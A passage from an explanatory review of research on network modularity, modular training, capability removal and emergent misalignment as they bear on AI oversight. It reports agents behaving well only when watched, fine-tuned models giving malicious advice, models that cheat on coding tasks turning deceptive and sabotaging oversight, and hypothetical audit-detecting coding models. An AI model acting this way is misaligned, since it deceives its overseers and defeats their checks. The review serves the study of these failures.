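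They then swapped the directions in which matching subcomponents write. As predicted, the model now completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", and most other text barely changed. This is better evidence than a successful deletion, because training had not optimised the parts for swapping. But the swapped completions were short memorised phrases, which are among the easiest things to edit.

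Larger abilities were harder to remove. Vigouroux and Sharkey also found 1,638 subcomponents that process CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. With only these active, the four-layer model still handled CSS fairly well but failed at every other language they tried. Deleting all 1,638 to remove CSS would also make the model worse at other text, because many of them process that text too. They could safely remove only a few with narrow jobs, such as one for indentation in CSS.

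Redundancy creates another difficulty. If either of two mechanisms can do the same job, the method can reduce the penalty on importance by marking one as important and the other as unimportant. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that a decomposition may lose mechanisms this way. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) notes that redundant or superposed representations are a reason to expect such backup mechanisms.

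It is also unclear whether the method works on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried it on one weight matrix in Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. They gave a language model four examples on which a component was active and one from a different component, and asked it to find the odd one out. The language model was right 20% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 62% for components from their own method.

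Cao and colleagues' method links each weight component to a feature in the activations, and trains the components to reproduce the output of their own matrix instead of the whole network's. They have used it on a model with 8 billion parameters. But they dropped the requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination, after finding that it had mixed or negative effects. Their components are easier to interpret but lack this property, which would let someone combine explanations safely. The comparison may also understate how well the adversarial method can perform, since Bushnaq and colleagues say it needs a lot of tuning for each new model.

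### Do understandable parts make an understandable whole?

Wentworth, who doubts that problem factorisation works widely enough for oversight, has a similar objection to taking networks apart. He understands how a transistor works, how transistors make up a processor, how a compiler turns a program into instructions for it, and how to write and train a neural network from scratch. He therefore understands every piece of a trained network and how the pieces connect, but not what the network does. He concludes that a system made of interpretable pieces isn't necessarily interpretable.

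He applies this to the idea of hiring ten thousand researchers to explain one small circuit each. With more pieces, more of the difficulty lies in combining the explanations, and the plan includes no method for doing that.

One reply is that people can choose to connect interpretable pieces in an interpretable way, as engineers do when they build large machines. On this view, the only danger is that an equally powerful opaque system might be easier to build. This is a good answer for systems people design, but nobody chooses how training connects the pieces of a neural network.

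A better reply is that with good interfaces, components affect each other only in a few expected ways, so people can combine many of them before the system does something nobody foresaw. Wentworth accepts this, and much of his research is about where good interfaces come from. Near-decomposability would help provide them, because each part would need only a little information about the rest.

The any-combination rule is a direct attempt to make explanations combine, but it guarantees only that the combined parts produce the right output. A person may still be unable to understand them together. The rule requires unused parts to have little effect, but it doesn't limit how strongly the 205 subcomponents in use on a typical token can interact, and these form 20,910 pairs. Bushnaq and colleagues traced two pathways through the 150 subcomponents behind "her" and did not try to explain the rest.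 Their diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but don't contain enough information to calculate the model's output. Early measurements suggest that these interactions are simpler than they could have been, though Bushnaq and colleagues call this far from definitive.

### The case against taking networks apart

Hendrycks and Hiscott go further than Wentworth, arguing in their AI Frontiers essay that most of this research should no longer be a priority. They were responding in part to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in April 2025 that he hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

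Their main argument is that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model wouldn't have needed to be so large. Any explanation short enough to grasp must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to leave out rare cases, which are often where the risks are.

They add that past methods have a poor record. One neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tested it on a different set of sentences. Researchers studying the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla took months to find a group of components for one task, and their explanation held up less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025 Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at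 detecting harmful intent.

The argument about length is weaker against parameter decomposition than it first appears, because the method doesn't compress the network. Each subcomponent in the four-layer model contains either 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so the 9,972 live ones contain between 15 and 38 million, compared with 28 million in the weights they describe. But the 205 subcomponents in use on each token contain less than 3% as many numbers as the weights. An inspector who only wanted to know why the model wrote one line of code therefore wouldn't need a short account of the whole model.

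But she would have to study all the parts to know what the model might do on other inputs. If their number grew in proportion to the weights, a model with a trillion weights would have about 350 million parts, and nobody could read that many descriptions. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to automate the work, but then someone has to check the AI that explains the parts, which is another scalable oversight problem.

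Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about rare cases is harder to answer. With only the important subcomponents on, the small model predicts text no better than it did 12% of the way through training, so the parts that the explanation omits account for much of what it learned later. The six-part explanation of "her" is also the kind of tidy story they warn about. However, in their swap, Vigouroux and Sharkey used the parts to predict what an edit would do, which is a kind of success that Hendrycks and Hiscott say the field lacks. It is still a small success, on a model that is tiny by current standards.

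Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns across many neurons, an approach they call representation engineering. For example, researchers find a pattern that correlates with honesty, then monitor or strengthen it. Like detecting a back door from its activation pattern, this could work even in a network that doesn't split into separate components. But a pattern that tracks honesty on ordinary inputs may not do so on inputs designed to break that correlation, so an overseer who relied on it would still have to test the worst case.

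## Training networks to be modular

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed networks after ordinary training. Other researchers change the training itself so that a network develops separate parts. This comes closer to a causal test of whether modularity helps oversight, because the researchers alter the structure and then measure the effects. But no study of modular training seems to have compared how often overseers find the same planted fault in a more modular and a less modular network. The studies so far use proxies for an overseer's accuracy, such as circuit size or how badly a model predicts text after a part is removed.

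### Choosing where a network learns

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. The network makes a prediction, and a backward pass through the network works out how each weight contributed to the error. Gradient routing, the method that Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, leaves the prediction alone but changes the backward pass. For each example, the developer chooses a multiplier α for every connection:

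routed gradient at v = Σ α(v,u) × (routed gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v

The sum runs over the components u that v feeds into. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the learning signal along that connection. Whenever the text is about viruses, a developer could block the signal everywhere except in one group of neurons. Knowledge of virology should then end up mostly in that group, and deleting the group should remove it.

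In a small test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraw them. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the numbers and 5–9 to the other. A separate network given only the second half could redraw 5–9, but it drew almost the same smudge for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation wouldn't have appeared by itself, because when they trained the compressor on only one set of digits, its code also worked well for the other set.

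### An agent that can see where the supervisor is looking

Cloud and colleagues then tried the method on an oversight problem. An agent moves around a grid of 25 squares containing a diamond and a ghost. An episode ends when the agent reaches either of them, or after 32 moves. The agent should go to the diamond, but the supervisor can tell the two apart only on squares under oversight. The diamond's square and the ghost's square are each under oversight with probability p, and the agent can see which ones are. It can therefore learn to behave well only under oversight, like the model that writes sound code only when its input suggests an audit.

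The agent's network contains two experts, which are small subnetworks, and a gate that blends their outputs. When an episode with oversight ends at a diamond, it trains only the diamond expert and the gate, which learns to switch that expert on. Episodes with oversight that end at a ghost train the ghost expert in the same way. All other episodes train the whole network normally. After training, Cloud and colleagues switch off the ghost expert.

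Two other training methods used the same labels for comparison. Naive training used every episode, with a penalty for reaching a ghost under oversight and a reward for reaching anything else. Data filtering discarded every episode whose ending the supervisor couldn't identify. With 5% oversight, the routed agent did about as well as the other two with 30%, and it had some success even with 1%. The naive agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight but still headed for nearby ghosts when there was no oversight. Data filtering failed at low oversight no matter how long training lasted.

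Cloud and colleagues also trained an agent on a similarly reduced number of episodes, but let the supervisor see how all of them ended. This agent eventually learned the task without any routing, so the main problem with the filtered data was that it was unrepresentative, since it came only from squares where the agent could see that it was under oversight. Separate modules were needed only to make up for unrepresentative labels.

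This is the most relevant result on modular training for oversight, because it measures whether the agent did what its supervisor wanted. It doesn't measure an overseer's accuracy, because the supervisor's labels were always correct where they existed and nobody had to judge difficult work. Cloud and colleagues call the setting simplistic and narrow, and they note that the method works only if the network still behaves coherently after losing a part. The agent can still walk to a diamond without its ghost expert, but removing the neurons a coding model uses to detect audits might also remove something it needs to write code.

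### Removing a capability

The same researchers trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters and tried to remove its knowledge of virology. They routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons.

The deletion initially raised prediction loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text and by only 1.69 on text about hazardous biology, so the deleted neurons were far from separate from the rest of the network. Cloud and colleagues repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, then tried to restore the virology by training on two examples of it. Afterward, loss was still 0.18 above its original value on hazardous biology and 0.03 above it on web text. This means the typical probability the model gave the correct token was about 17% lower than before on biology and 3% lower on web text. The deletion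 made a real difference on biology, but it was far from removing all of the model's knowledge of virology.

The gap was nearly as large when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation. They attribute this to what they call absorption. Once a group of neurons has learned something useful from the labelled examples, it also helps predict related unlabelled text, so training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn the same thing. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to a single direction, and "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also ended up close to it.

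Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserve 64 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in each layer for the topic they want to remove. Text labeled as being about that topic updates only the reserved parts. For some of the other text, they switch the reserved parts off so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text with no clear label updates the whole network.

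One measure of separation is leakage, the share of the unlabelled material on a topic that the network effectively learns outside the parts reserved for that topic. In one experiment, a model with 64 million parameters was trained on stories in English and Spanish, with 144 million tokens of the Spanish left unlabelled. After the reserved parts were deleted, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Data filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because it treats unlabelled Spanish like any other text. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

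They then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The table shows how much less training an ordinary model would need to match it on each subject. A value of 38% means the model does as well as an ordinary one given 62% of the training.

| Subject | Selective gradient masking | Filtering out biology | Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment |
|---|---|---|---|
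| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The filtered models did better than usual on general knowledge because the time saved was used to train them on more general text. Masking reduces general knowledge only slightly. But removing biology this way also set the model back by 38% on neighbouring subjects, which suggests that biology is quite strongly coupled to them. Masking also made biology harder to learn. Even with the reserved parts in place, the model with the strictest mask was only as good at biology as an ordinary model 15% of the way through training. Looser masks reduced this problem.

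The removal was hard to undo. The masked model needed 350 retraining steps to recover its knowledge of biology, as many as the strictly filtered model, while a model that had "unlearned" biology after ordinary training needed only 50. *Memorization Sinks*, a 2025 paper on isolating memorised text in removable neurons, argues that removal after ordinary training is fundamentally limited, because the parts that memorise become entangled with the parts that generalise.

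Shilov, Cloud and colleagues measured prediction loss, not an overseer's accuracy or performance on real tasks. They describe their small models as a proof of concept.

### Removing most of the connections

Gradient routing controls which data train which weights. Another approach is to force most weights to be zero during training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with language models trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

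They measured interpretability by circuit size. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of components that could do the task with every other component fixed at its average activation, then counted the connections within that set. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The search removes components but not individual connections, so a circuit in an ordinary model includes every weight between its remaining components, even those with little effect. The 16-fold figure may therefore overstate the difference in complexity.

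One circuit determines whether a piece of text in Python should close with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, another indicates which kind it is, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the text. The circuit has nine connections. Its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher might be able to trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. A circuit for counting nested brackets is less isolated. Its six main channels have 283 connections, and the parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217.

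Gao and colleagues also used the bracket circuit to predict a new failure, which is a better test than whether the circuit is small. The circuit estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the wrong number of brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An overseer could use this kind of understanding to anticipate failures. But the researchers chose three circuits that looked simple, spent about a day on each, and didn't compare how well people predict failures in sparse and ordinary models.

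*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the finding from circuits to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they say it will be infeasible to train interpretable frontier models this way. They suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing one, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge, which made the ordinary model much more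 likely to write a single quotation mark. They propose doing the same for a narrow but important behaviour such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than explaining a whole model.

### Penalising links between clusters

Networks can also be trained explicitly to form clusters, as some of Filan and colleagues' networks were. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) gave every neuron a position in space and penalised long connections, which produced visible modules in networks for simple tasks. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* extends this penalty to agents that learn by trial and error.

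Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divide the neurons of a layer into k equal groups before training. They then reward the network for a high value of

C = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

With random weights, C is about 1/k. In a network trained normally on photographs, a search for the best two groups found a C of 0.6, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. When trained with the reward, a one-layer network learned a simple arithmetic task perfectly, and its groups became completely separate.

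It is harder to tell whether these groups do different jobs, and the researchers have changed their answer. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) reported an early version of the method in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, then withdrew the paper because some of its interpretations were wrong and the techniques didn't scale well. The February 2025 version of the later paper still reported specialised clusters, including one that was necessary and sufficient for recognising deer. But in the revised abstract, they conclude that clustered models show no more task specialisation than ordinary ones, although the clustered models have smaller circuits.

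This fits Béna and Goodman's finding that groups with few connections between them can still perform much the same functions. It also suggests that circuit size is a poor substitute for an overseer's accuracy. With four completely separate groups, three quarters of the weights in a layer are zero, so no circuit can contain them. The circuits could shrink for that reason alone, without becoming easier to understand. The revised study includes language models from the Pythia and Gemma families, none of them close to frontier scale, and its abstract doesn't mention any test with overseers.

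### Modular training in larger models

The largest of these experiments uses a mixture of experts, a network whose layers are divided into many subnetworks, called experts, with a router that picks a few of them for each token. The experts tend to specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation rather than subjects, so a page about physics needs most of them. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) made one change to training, which was to restrict the router to the same pool of experts for every token in a document. Most documents stay on one subject, so groups of experts came to specialise in subjects such as health or politics without anyone labelling the documents.

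Wang and colleagues' model has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion of them for each token. They measured modularity by keeping only the experts most relevant to a subject and testing the model on that subject. Its score fell by about 1 percentage point with a quarter of the experts and by about 3 with an eighth. A standard mixture of experts lost about 10 and 15 points. They say that their full model matches the standard one, but it scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four of five sets of tests. That penalty is still tiny compared with that of weight-sparse training.

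These tests show that a small group of experts is almost sufficient for a subject, but not that the group is necessary. A developer who wanted to remove biology would also have to check that the remaining experts can't do biology. Wang and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, having overseers watch which experts are active and look more closely if a maths question activates the ones for creative writing.

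In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested removing modules from models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They added four small modules to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In their main experiments, on models with 800 million parameters, text about virology always trained the virology module and trained the network's shared core half the time. Training the core on virology text more often would make the model better at virology but the module less separate. After training, a developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

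Like the studies of biology and Spanish, this one measures prediction loss, which Roland and colleagues convert into the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss. A lower share means better removal. When they labelled only half of the training data, the share was 0.60 on subjects whose modules were off, compared with 0.85 for data filtering. With complete labels, the two methods worked about equally well. But filtering needs a separate training run for each version, so the five versions they compared would take five times as much training. The modules increase the active parameters in the affected part of each layer by at most 10%.

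Roland and colleagues also checked whether the modules interfere with one another, which is closer to a direct test of weak coupling. The model did as well on virology with all four modules on as with only the virology module on, although it had never trained with all four on together. When they instead trained a small add-on for each subject after the main training, combining the add-ons made performance worse. They don't yet know why the modules combine better than the add-ons.

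Removal with both modules and filtering became more effective as the models grew, but the results at 2 and 5 billion parameters come from single runs. Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the study, says it hasn't tried the method at frontier scale or in any Claude model. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

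Entanglement is likely to be a bigger problem for oversight than for access control. A developer can collect papers on virology and label them, but it is much harder to label the text from which a model learns to recognise an audit or hide a bug. Writing a subtle back door also takes mostly the same skills as writing good code. If a few examples of deception are labelled, absorption might bring the rest into the same module, but these experiments don't test that. They also don't show whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Roland and colleagues say this training could either strengthen or erode it.

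## Whether narrow training stays narrow

Fine-tuning lets researchers test how strongly a network's parts are coupled without first identifying the parts. They train a model on one narrow subject and check what changes on other subjects. If the parts were weakly coupled under training, fine-tuning on code would change little outside code. Since early 2025, researchers have found that such fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on almost any subject, though how far the change spreads depends heavily on the data and the training method.

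### Emergent misalignment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known case. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with code containing a security flaw that the answer did not mention. As they expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user complained about a husband, for instance, it suggested hiring a hitman.

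This effect is called emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

These rates depend on how researchers measure them. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. An AI judge usually decides which answers count as misaligned, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the rate shifts substantially when researchers re-score the same answers with a different judge or threshold.

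Betley and colleagues also trained three kinds of control model. One learned from secure code and another from examples of complying with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but with a user who asked for it, for example for educational purposes. None became misaligned in a way similar to the original insecure-code model. The third control is the most informative because the code is the same, so skill at writing flawed code can't explain the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the cause is the intent the examples imply, since an assistant that secretly puts flaws in a user's code is probably malicious in other ways too.

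However, when Nadaf repeated the comparison on a smaller open model with 14 billion parameters, the educational versions gave misaligned answers slightly more often (4.5–8.0%) than the insecure ones (1.8–5.2%).

Narrow lessons other than insecure code also spread. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. The result also appeared in other OpenAI models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each answer instead of an example to copy. A score contains much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the training drew on something already present in the model.

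### Persona directions

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They shortlisted 1,000 features that had become more active, tested each by adding its direction to the activations, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest of these responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the toxic persona. Adding its direction to the original model's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed the behaviour.

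One proposed explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Imitating a character who gives harmful advice makes the narrow training examples more probable, so training strengthens the model's tendency to imitate that character, including its other behaviour.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are a simpler way to find such directions. A researcher runs a model once with an instruction to be evil and once with an instruction to be kind, and takes the difference in its activations. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then shows the trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes persona vectors as "gateway features" because they change behaviour in almost all contexts.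 This makes them hubs, like consumption in Simon's economy.

Nadaf tested whether the spread needs a structure of this kind. Before fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model, Nadaf identified a small set of persona directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to a model without this fine-tuning raised its rate of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

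But the removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. It may therefore have left the model unable to play any bad character, rather than cutting a link between one subject and the others. Removing the directions after fine-tuning worked less well, eliminating only about a third of the misalignment, and three attempts to edit the disposition out of the weights failed.

Models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets also seem to use some of the same components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. They ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were unrelated,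 the expected number of such heads would be about 0.001. All the top heads were in the same six layers, but the expected number would still be only about 0.01 if the rankings were limited to the 96 heads in those layers.

Replacing the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine. These figures come from just nine prompts, but they suggest that much of the coupling between distant subjects passes through a small part of the network.

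A few strengthened directions explain only part of emergent misalignment. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning also weakened some features, and reactivating certain ones realigned misaligned models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat a model as a character, and focuses on how similar the training data are, for the original model, to other material. Both accounts could be right, since a persona direction might be what makes bad medical advice and bad financial advice similar for the model.

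### Lessons that stayed narrow

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that the training method can determine whether what a model learns from insecure code spreads to other behavior. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a less compute-intensive method that freezes the original weights and adds a small correction to each matrix. The correction's rank is the number of independent directions it can use. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

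| Training data | What training could change | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | LoRA correction of rank 32 | 3.4% |
| Insecure code | All weights | 0.3% |
| Bad medical advice | All weights | 22% |
| Good medical advice | All weights | 1% |

In a separate series of LoRA runs on insecure code, the misalignment rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. The fully trained model often answered ordinary questions with code, which could have hidden misalignment, but few of its coherent prose answers were misaligned either.

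One proposed explanation is that a low-rank correction has too little room to learn the new skill separately, so training strengthens an existing persona that happens to write insecure code. With more room, training can learn the skill separately. If this is right, coupling under training isn't a fixed property of a network. Training on the same data from the same starting weights had broad or narrow effects, depending on what the method could change.

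That explanation doesn't make full training safe, as the medical result shows. The persona direction is also an unreliable target. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed a model's activations away from it during full training on bad medical advice, the rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. Nadaf had instead removed the direction. Pushing against it may have caused training to compensate.

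The form of the training data also affects whether narrow training stays narrow. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did.

Developers can also limit which habits a model learns from its training data by changing the prompts in that data. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried this with training answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. They added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every example, then removed it after training. The model then answered in English, often in capitals.

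Tan and colleagues did the same with insecure code, using the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model still learned to write insecure code but was much less misaligned on other subjects than when trained without the instruction. They suggest that the instruction makes the bad behaviour unsurprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. The educational control may work for the same reason.

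Some of this containment is only apparent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports tests of inoculation, diluting bad data with good, and later training on good data. Each could produce a model that did well on standard questions but was still broadly misaligned when a prompt contained certain cues. An overseer who tried only ordinary prompts would wrongly conclude that the training's effects had stayed narrow.

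### Changing a single fact

Even an edit to a single fact should change some of a model's other answers. If a developer edits a model so that the footballer Lionel Messi plays for a different team, the model's answers about his league should also change. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls these changes ripple effects. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that edit the weights directly score below 50% on average in tests of whether these related answers change correctly.

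Edits also change answers that should have stayed the same. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a network of 432,562 facts, linking two facts if they share a person, place or thing. They fine-tuned four models on false replacements for some facts, such as Lyon being the capital of France, then repeated questions that the models had answered correctly. Errors appeared up to five links away from the replaced facts.

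Across roughly 139,000 pairs of an edited fact and another fact, about 36% of the answers that were correct before the edit became wrong after it. Some of these may be changes of wording rather than real errors, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected one or a known alias. Facts that share their answer with many other facts were the most likely to go wrong, and editing them generally caused the most errors in other facts.

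Damage can also reach facts with no obvious connection to the edit. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, compared a model's activations for pairs of facts before editing one of them. The more similar the activations, the more the edit disturbed the other fact, with rank correlations between about 0.70 and 0.92 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). They chose pairs with a wide range of disturbances, which probably makes the correlations higher than they would be for random pairs. Even so, a developer could use this measure to decide which facts to check after an edit.

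The results are closer to Simon's picture when the aim is to remove a whole topic. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods for making a model forget hazardous biology. All eight damaged nearby topics most and topics further away in meaning less. The pattern was nearly identical in four models, so they suspect that it depends more on the removal method than on the model. This fits Drake and Eberstadt's finding that the same network can look tightly or loosely coupled under different kinds of training.

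### Why good lessons need to spread

Scalable oversight depends on lessons spreading from one task to another, even though that spread has mostly looked like a fault so far. People can check a model's work on only some tasks, and training on those improves its work on the rest only if the lesson carries over. If a model's behaviour on small code changes were completely uncoupled from its behaviour on large ones, rewarding honest reports about small changes would not make its report on a 30,000-line pull request any more honest.

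Before 2025, researchers were already testing two kinds of generalisation. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one, much as people would have to supervise a model more capable than themselves. In easy-to-hard generalisation, a model trains on easy examples and then attempts harder ones. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) summarises the early results. Burns and colleagues found that a weak supervisor could make a strong model less harmful while preserving some of its abilities, and Sun and colleagues found that good behaviour learned from simple examples carried over to more complex ones.

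Shin and colleagues added that weak-to-strong generalisation relies on training examples that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. Suppose a reviewer rejects code changes because they lack tests, and some of those changes also contain a subtle timing fault she can't see. The model could learn from her rejections that the timing fault is bad too. If subtle faults never appeared alongside obvious ones, the model couldn't learn about them from her judgements. Mai and colleagues note that both approaches assume the supervisor can give useful feedback on at least some examples.

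Research on emergent misalignment provides newer evidence that the benefits of good training generalise. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. When they used secure code instead, the rate fell to 0.1%. The model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code, so the training had improved its general behaviour more than its coding. But this experiment restored good behaviour that GPT-4o had shown before its brief bad training. Instilling behaviour that a model had never learned would probably be harder.

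### From sound parts to a sound whole

Amplification also depends on good behaviour carrying over from subtasks to the way a model combines them. Mai and colleagues propose training a planner to divide hard tasks into subtasks that an AI of roughly human ability can solve and judge. A separate program checks whether the complete solution is correct, but nobody judges whether it respects what people want. They therefore rely on the "part-to-complete generalisation hypothesis" that a planner trained on aligned solutions to subtasks will learn to combine them into aligned solutions to whole tasks.

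Their example is an assistant that books a restaurant for a group. Its three subtasks are to ask a person which restaurants they like, find one that everybody likes, and book a table. Under a sensible plan, the assistant asks everyone, finds the overlap and makes one booking. Under a bad plan, it books every restaurant that anyone mentions and looks for the overlap afterwards. If five people each named one restaurant they all like and two that nobody else named, it would make 15 bookings, five of them at the same place. Each question and booking could be flawless by itself, because the fault is in how the plan combines them.

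Mai and colleagues suggest limiting how a planner can combine subtasks and having the judge read a summary of the whole solution. They also advise against making the subtasks too simple, because that moves more of the difficult logic into the step that combines them. Dividing work ever more finely may therefore not make oversight easier. The hypothesis is still a proposal, and they say researchers need to measure how far it holds for different tasks and models.

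### Which couplings an overseer would want

Weak coupling makes a fault easier to locate, since its effects stay near its source. With strong coupling, training can affect work that nobody can check, whether the training is good or bad. An overseer can't rely on her training being good, because people who struggle to judge difficult work will sometimes reward wrong answers.

It may not take many mistakes in the training data to make a model misaligned. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of right and wrong answers and found mild misalignment when 25% of the health advice was wrong, although it took 75% for code. They also found that models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, even though they showed no broad misalignment on the usual questions. Strong coupling therefore becomes less useful and more dangerous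 as supervision gets less accurate.

A strongly connected hub can also help an overseer find a problem. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the usual questions still showed no misalignment. Someone watching that one feature would have had an earlier warning than someone testing behaviour across many subjects. Part of the cause was easy to find even though the effects were widespread. Wang and colleagues caution that they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, which a real overseer might not.

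An overseer would probably want some of a model's behaviors to be more tightly coupled than others. She'd want a correction to one fact to change the facts that follow from it and leave the rest alone. Training the model on a new programming language shouldn't change its medical advice. But honesty should affect everything the model does, including work she can't judge.

Above all, a supervisor would want strong coupling between a model's behavior when she is checking and when she isn't. A model with a separate mechanism for detecting audits could learn to be honest only during them. Cloud and colleagues' naively trained agent similarly learned to avoid ghosts only under oversight. A network that was honest only during audits might be more modular than one that was honest everywhere, but it would be much harder to supervise by testing its behavior.

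Inoculation prompting, like gradient routing, suggests that developers may be able to choose some of these couplings without changing how modular the whole network is, though the control is still imperfect. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a version that uses added weights instead of a written instruction to elicit an unwanted trait during training. The basic form strongly suppresses the unwanted trait afterwards, but the model keeps less of the wanted trait than it does with inoculation prompting.

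## Oversight trials with and without access to the network's internals

An overseer who suspects that a model behaves differently when nobody is checking can study what it writes, examine its internals, or both. Researchers test overseers by giving them problems with known answers and counting how many they get right. Access to the model's activations has helped in some trials, but in the broadest comparison of auditing tools, those that used only text gave the best results.

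### Dividing work among people and prompts

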